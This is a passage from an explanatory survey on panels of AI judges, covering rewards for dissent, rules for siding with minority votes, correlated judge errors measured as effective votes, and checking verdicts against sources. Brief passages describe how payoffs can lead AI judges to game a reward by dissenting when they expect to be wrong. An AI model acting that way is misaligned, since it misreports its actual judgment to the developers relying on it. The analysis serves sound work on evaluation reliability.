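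The net loss combines larger changes in both directions. In the hardest test for Qwen2.5 14B, peers that had always agreed with it switched to the wrong answer it was most likely to choose. After reinforcement learning, the share of right answers it gave up fell from 46.0% to 42.3%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 13.9% to 16.7%. Training by imitation had a much worse side effect. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers corrected rose by 6.6 points, but the share of right answers kept fell by 16.3 points.

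Whether a model saw peers' answers during training also mattered. Song and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 7B on questions alone and another on questions that came with peers' answers, using the same reward. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, the first version scored 84% alone but only 65% among peers, while the second scored 77% alone and 74% among peers. Ordinary training for accuracy can therefore produce a judge that does well alone but much worse when it sees other judges' answers. Practice with unreliable peers largely prevented this drop here, without any bonus for dissent.

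*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) describes a training reward aimed more directly at influence. It teaches a system when to let one agent see another's answer and when to cut the connection, rather than when to dissent. The system earns 2 points if seeing the other answer changes an agent's answer from wrong to right, and loses 2 if it changes the answer from right to wrong. It earns 1 point for cutting the connection when the agent is already right. Like a truth-contingent bonus, this reward requires an answer key, but only during training.

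A developer can also train a separate model to settle disagreements. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built an auditor that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and compares the evidence for each branch. They trained it on cases where the popular branch was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that it couldn't succeed by following the majority. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% on competition mathematics problems.

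Those two percentages cover only cases where the majority was wrong, so they leave out any correct majorities that the auditor overturned. Overall accuracy includes both. In one debate system, using the auditor instead of a majority vote raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.5% to 87.4%, so it must have corrected about four more answers than it spoiled per 100 questions.

### When to side with the minority

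Discussion alone seldom corrects a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), groups rarely reversed an incorrect majority, although agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. The developer may therefore want to give dissenting votes extra weight after the judges have finished.

How much weight a dissenter deserves depends on the judges' accuracy. Suppose three judges vote independently, and two that are each right two times in three agree. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favor of their verdict. A third judge who disagrees should prevail only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the odds favor it by 9 to 4. Real judges' errors overlap, so a developer would do better to use cases with known answers to measure how often each judge is right when it is the only dissenter. Rewarding judges for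 the number of majorities they correctly opposed would not be enough, because a judge that always dissented would score highest.

Extra weight also can't help if nobody dissents. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) looked at panels of three AI judges that checked claims against evidence and could report that the evidence conflicted. In 27 cases, the panel wrongly gave a definite verdict on conflicting evidence. In 13 of them, one judge had reported the conflict but was outvoted. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake.

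A simpler rule works if the developer knows which way the judges tend to err. *Beyond Consensus* used 14 judges that were too ready to accept bad answers, so it let any four of them veto an answer. Across six models whose outputs people had also labeled, this cut the largest error from 14.8% under majority voting to 2.8%. The veto is safe only if judges seldom reject good answers. If 14 independent judges each wrongly rejected 5% of good answers, the panel would veto 0.4% of good answers, but that share would rise to 30% if each judge wrongly rejected 20%.

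He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, tried to decide case by case whether to side with the dissenter. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions from six test sets. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter.

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier, not a language model. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout, how many endorsements each side's reasoning received, and how GPT-4o rated the quality of the arguments. It then estimates the chance that the dissenter is right and overturns the majority only if that chance is high enough. He and colleagues compared it with several other rules:

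| Rule for two-to-one votes | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −336 |
| Let GPT-4o decide after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −24 |
| Simpler classifier with the same 22 features | 24 | 12 | +12 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +30 |

The net gain of 30 correct answers is 1.7% of all the questions. On GSM8K, Minority Sentinel corrected 11 wrong majorities and overturned no correct ones, perhaps because disagreements about arithmetic leave clear signs. On CommonsenseQA, it corrected only three and overturned two.

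He et al. conclude that GPT-4o failed because it shares blind spots with the debaters. Its record also fits a simpler explanation, that it overturned too many majorities. It could tell good dissents from bad ones to some extent, since it was right 43% of the time when it overturned a majority, well above the 26% expected from siding with dissenters at random. Minority Sentinel benefited from a cutoff that the researchers chose separately for each test set to maximize its net gain. They chose it on the same cases they used to report the results, which makes the gain look larger. With one cutoff for all six sets, also chosen in hindsight, the gain fell to 1.1%.

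The nine cases where Minority Sentinel wrongly overturned the majority also show how an assigned role can mislead. He and colleagues had told GPT-4o mini to act as a rigorous auditor who resists conformity, and it was the dissenter in six of them. A judge told to resist conformity will do so even when it is wrong, and its persistence then looks like a sign of good evidence.

A bonus paid only for correct answers could reward the same mistake. In these 686 votes, dissenters were right about a quarter of the time. If a correct minority answer paid three times as much as a correct majority one, a judge who knew only that rate would earn more on average by siding with the dissenters, even though it would be wrong about three times in four.

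## Panels whose judges make the same mistakes

Paying judges to dissent can help only if at least one of them has evidence against the popular verdict and would otherwise withhold it. Judges that make the same mistakes when they work separately may have no such evidence.

### Nine judges that voted separately

Kohli tested nine models as judges on 1,000 items from each of three sets of language-inference questions. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. No judge saw another's answer. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

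Kohli scored each judge 1 on every item it got wrong and 0 on the rest, then calculated the correlation between the scores of each of the 36 pairs of judges. A correlation of 1 would mean that two judges erred on exactly the same items. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.39.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts this average, ρ, into effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the n judges on the panel:

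effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula for the number of effective votes, m, comes from comparing variances. If v is the variance of one judge's error record, the share of n judges who are wrong has variance v/n when their errors are independent and v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n when each pair of judges has error correlation ρ. Setting the second expression equal to v/m gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For the nine judges on MNLI, m is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would amount to fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

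Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. The last column of the table shows the majority's simulated score if each judge had kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others.

| Test set | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
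| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel still had some value, because its average member was right on only 67.5% of MNLI items and a developer without an answer key can't tell which judge is best. But agreement among the judges was a poor guarantee that they were right. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On 29 of those 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so about one in eleven of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts was wrong.

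Ambiguous questions explain only part of the overlap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges voted without seeing each other's verdicts, so they were not following one another, though Kohli calls the pattern herding. A perfect payoff for dissent would make judges who can see each other's verdicts vote on their own evidence alone, as these judges already did. It would therefore give this panel a majority accuracy of 72% on MNLI, not 94%.

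More sophisticated ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI result to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, probably because it rates judges that share mistakes as reliable when they agree with each other.

### Sixteen votes from one model

Asking one model repeatedly gives a similar result. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini models look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different visitors. Each panel consisted of 16 votes from one model with one prompt. The correlation between votes ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 across three such panels:

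- At 0.34, 16 votes amount to 16/(1 + 15 × 0.34) = 16/6.1, or about 2.6 effective votes.
- At 0.51, they amount to 16/(1 + 15 × 0.51) = 16/8.65, or about 1.9.

These figures aren't strictly comparable with Kohli's, because Dooskin measured the correlation between votes, not between errors. Judges that agreed because the answer was obvious would also have few effective votes by this measure. But obvious answers don't explain the agreement here. Panels of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real winners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one test, all 36 votes from two panels favored an interactive sign-up process over the plain form that won.

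Dooskin, whose company sells such predictions, blames folk wisdom about web design that the models picked up in training. People seem to pick it up too. Fifteen experienced practitioners agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority was right on 24 of 50 tests. By the same formula, they amounted to 1.8 effective experts. Screenshots may contain little information about which page will win, so this is an extreme case.

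Other panels have similarly few effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to between 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. Such panels can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of models and prompts that amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, and it outperformed every individual judge.

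A larger effective size doesn't guarantee much more accuracy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tried every possible panel of five or seven judges from a pool of 32. Panels that were more accurate than a reference panel nearly always also had a larger effective size. But the most improved panels gained less than one percentage point in accuracy, while their effective size grew by 34% to 91%.

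To predict a panel's accuracy, a developer needs a model of how errors are distributed across cases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, assumed that a judge's chance of being right varies from case to case, and matched the spread of those chances to the measured correlation. For repeated votes of one model, the median error in predicted majority accuracy was 0.8 points on one test set and 0.4 on another. Assuming independence gave errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points.

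Newer judges with a different design make many of the same mistakes as language models. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On the 84 graded-criteria errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

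Some of those errors are debatable, since human raters disagreed about 62 of the 72 Jev errors that more than one person rated. But using each company's more expensive model changed little. Those models' verdicts repeated Jev's errors 94.8% of the time and the Decider's 79.8% of the time.

### When the evidence misleads every judge

A bonus for dissent can get judges to reveal information they would otherwise withhold, but it can't give them information that none of them has. Suppose an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty, and most web pages about the treaty contain the same mistake. Nine judges trained on those pages all believe the answer is correct. A well-tuned bonus makes each judge report its own signal, so all nine wrongly say "correct". A much larger bonus would make some of them say "incorrect", but they would have said the same if the answer had given the right year.

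Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, studied juries whose members all see the same evidence, as in a courtroom, but can interpret it independently. They proved that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That limit is typically below 1, so unlike in Condorcet's theorem, adding jurors can't make a correct majority virtually certain.

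A version of their model shows how much a payoff can still achieve. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in three cases out of four, and each judge independently reads it correctly five times in six. A judge is right if it reads sound evidence correctly or misreads misleading evidence, so it is right with probability (3/4 × 5/6) + (1/4 × 1/6) = 2/3, the same accuracy as in the earlier examples. But the judges' errors now have a correlation of 0.375, so nine judges amount to 2.25 effective votes, about as many as Kohli found.

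The table compares this panel with the earlier one, whose judges had independent signals. In both panels, each judge sees all the verdicts given before its own and understands how the judges' evidence is related.

| Payoff | Majority, independent signals | Majority, shared evidence | Individual, independent signals | Individual, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 79.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 71.1% |
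| Flat bonus of 0.4 | 84.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| Flat bonus of 0.5 | 84.5% | 72.6% | 74.5% | 52.5% |
| Every judge reports its own signal | 85.5% | 74.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

When judges share evidence, the well-chosen bonus of 0.4 raises majority accuracy by little more than one point instead of five. Even perfect reporting raises it by only about 1.5 points, and it lowers individual accuracy by more than four. In the quarter of cases where the evidence is misleading, the majority is wrong 99% of the time under honest reporting, slightly more often than under copying.

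A second problem appears when the bonus is 0.5. The popular verdict never has more than a 75% chance of being right, however many judges agree, because the evidence may be misleading. A judge therefore expects less than 0.75 from agreeing and more than 0.75 (0.25 plus the bonus) from dissenting, so every judge that sees a lead votes against it.

Mann's halving schedule also fails here, because at a lead of two, a judge with a supporting signal has an expected reward of 0.19 for agreeing and 0.25 for dissenting. Judges that overlooked the shared evidence would respond to a bonus of 0.5 as they do to one of 0.4, but a developer can't count on them overlooking it. To set a bonus, the developer therefore needs to know both how accurate each judge is alone and how often the judges are wrong together when they vote without seeing each other's votes.

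### Paying agents to look at different evidence

Mann and Helbing proposed a payoff that influences agents earlier, when they decide what to look at. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* models a group predicting an outcome, such as whether a country's GDP will rise above trend. A weighted sum of many factors, each independently pointing up or down, determines the outcome. Each agent can observe only one factor and votes the way it points, and the majority vote is the group's prediction. Over time, agents who earn less copy higher earners' choice of factor.

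Mann and Helbing compared three payoffs:

- A fixed reward pays the same for every correct vote.
- A market reward divides a fixed sum among everyone who votes correctly, much as a prediction market does.
- A minority reward pays for a correct vote only when fewer than half of the agents are correct.

If one factor has a weight of 3 and four others each have a weight of 1, the heavy factor predicts the outcome correctly unless all four light ones oppose it, so it is right 15 times in 16. Each light factor is right 9 times in 16. With the fixed reward, everyone ends up watching the heavy factor, so the group is also right 15 times in 16.

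The market reward attracts some agents to the light factors, because the few agents there split the whole reward whenever the heavy factor is wrong. But agents stop moving once about 13% have left the heavy factor. The remaining 87% still outvote them, so the group is no more accurate than before.

With the minority reward, agents earn nothing when the majority is right. When the heavy factor is wrong, only the agents watching light factors earn a reward, so others keep joining them until fewer than half still watch the heavy factor. The group is then right every time, but individual accuracy has fallen from 94% to about 75%.

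In Mann and Helbing's simulations, the differences in accuracy between payoffs grew with the number of factors. With fewer than ten factors, the group was more than 90% accurate under every payoff. With 10,000, accuracy was about 65% under the market reward, about 80% when agents were spread evenly over all the factors, and close to 100% under the minority reward. Under the market reward, 90% of factors received almost no attention, while under the minority reward each factor received attention in proportion to its weight. The minority reward pays agents when fewer than half are right, and changing that threshold to 40% or 60% always made the group less accurate.

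These figures are for very large populations. In smaller groups, the minority reward still outperformed the other payoffs when there were at most about ten factors per agent. For nine judges, that would be up to about 90 factors, although nine judges who each see one factor would miss most of the evidence.

The near-perfect accuracy also requires that the factors together fully determine the outcome, so that a large enough group can see everything that matters. Mann and Helbing show in the supplement to their paper that the ideal division of attention remains stable when factors are correlated, if enough independent variation is left. If all the factors always point the same way, there is effectively only one, and the argument fails. Judges that all rely on the same mistaken web pages are in that position, because paying them to look elsewhere doesn't help if they have no other sources.

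### Different prompts, models and tools

A developer who runs a whole panel can assign different evidence to each judge without paying them to seek it out. For a piece of code, one judge could run the tests, another compare the code with the specification, and a third look for security flaws. Minority rewards would be more useful when the developer doesn't know which kinds of evidence matter. After many cases with known answers, the developer could give more seats to the kinds of judge that had been right when most of the panel was wrong.

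Changing only the wording of the instructions is unlikely to stop judges from making the same mistakes. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the answers more random, and the number of effective votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. All nine judges received the same change in each test, so these results don't rule out a benefit from giving each judge a different prompt. Dooskin mixed votes from two prompts and, separately, from two models, but the mixed panels performed about the same as panels with a single prompt or model.

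The evidence on mixing model families is less consistent. *SynthAVE* found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and the most similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60.

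Evidence from a new source is more promising, but an extra vote may be a poor way to use it. If eight judges share a mistake and the ninth has run a test that proves them wrong, the majority still gives the wrong verdict. The ninth vote matters only when the other eight are evenly split. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the number of effective votes can therefore fail to reflect the value of a new signal, because it averages over all cases and the signal may help mainly in a small, identifiable group of them. A developer may do better to use the new evidence to check the panel's verdict.

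### Checking agreement against sources

*JuryProbe* does this for panels that decide whether factual claims are true. Its main panel has three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. They first judge each claim without any source. Zhou and Lin, who designed the system, took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made false versions by changing a number or a name.

The system first tests the panel on claims with known answers. It treats agreement as risky if three conditions hold:

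- The judges' false acceptances have an average correlation above 0.15.
- The judges unanimously accept false claims more than 1.5 times as often as independent errors would produce.
- Chance is unlikely to explain that excess (p < 0.05).

If the panel meets all three conditions, the system sends every claim that the majority accepts back to the same judges, along with a trusted source. It rejects the claim unless the majority accepts it again. The judges do not review rejected claims again.

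Zhou and Lin compared this with several alternatives, including one that checks a claim only when the judges disagree. The percentages are averages over ten random divisions of the claims. The last column shows the number of calls to a judge with a source, out of a possible 900.

| Method | False claims accepted, changed numbers | False claims accepted, changed names | True claims accepted, changed numbers | Calls with a source, changed numbers |
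|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority without sources | 42.7% | 11.9% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Check when judges disagree | 20.1% | 3.5% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements misses unanimous mistakes. Rewarding dissent wouldn't reveal them either if none of the three judges had evidence against the claim.

All of the improvement came from checking claims against sources. Once JuryProbe labels a panel risky, it behaves exactly like a system that checks every accepted claim. The preliminary test only helps a developer decide when to skip those checks. On one set of claims, the test found no risk in any of the ten divisions, which avoided source lookups for about 28% of claims but raised false acceptances from 0.9% to 1.3%.

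The perfect scores also depended on sources that directly contradicted the false claims. Zhou and Lin tried a simple search tool on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. When the tool returned one sentence, it found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims. False acceptances still fell, from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. The judges apparently rejected many true claims because the search hadn't found support for them.

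A source can also lead judges to overlook mistakes they would otherwise catch. The panel accepted 1.3% of self-contradictory false claims when it had no sources and 13.8% when it had them. JuryProbe can't cause more false claims to be accepted, because its second look can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. But the judges all share the same trusted source, so if it is wrong, they may again make the same mistake.

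The preliminary test can also go out of date. Zhou and Lin took a panel that had passed it and gradually replaced the false claims with ones containing changed numbers. Once they had replaced them all, the panel accepted 42.9% of false claims without a check. Repeating the test after replacing only a tenth of the claims would have flagged the panel in nine of the ten divisions.
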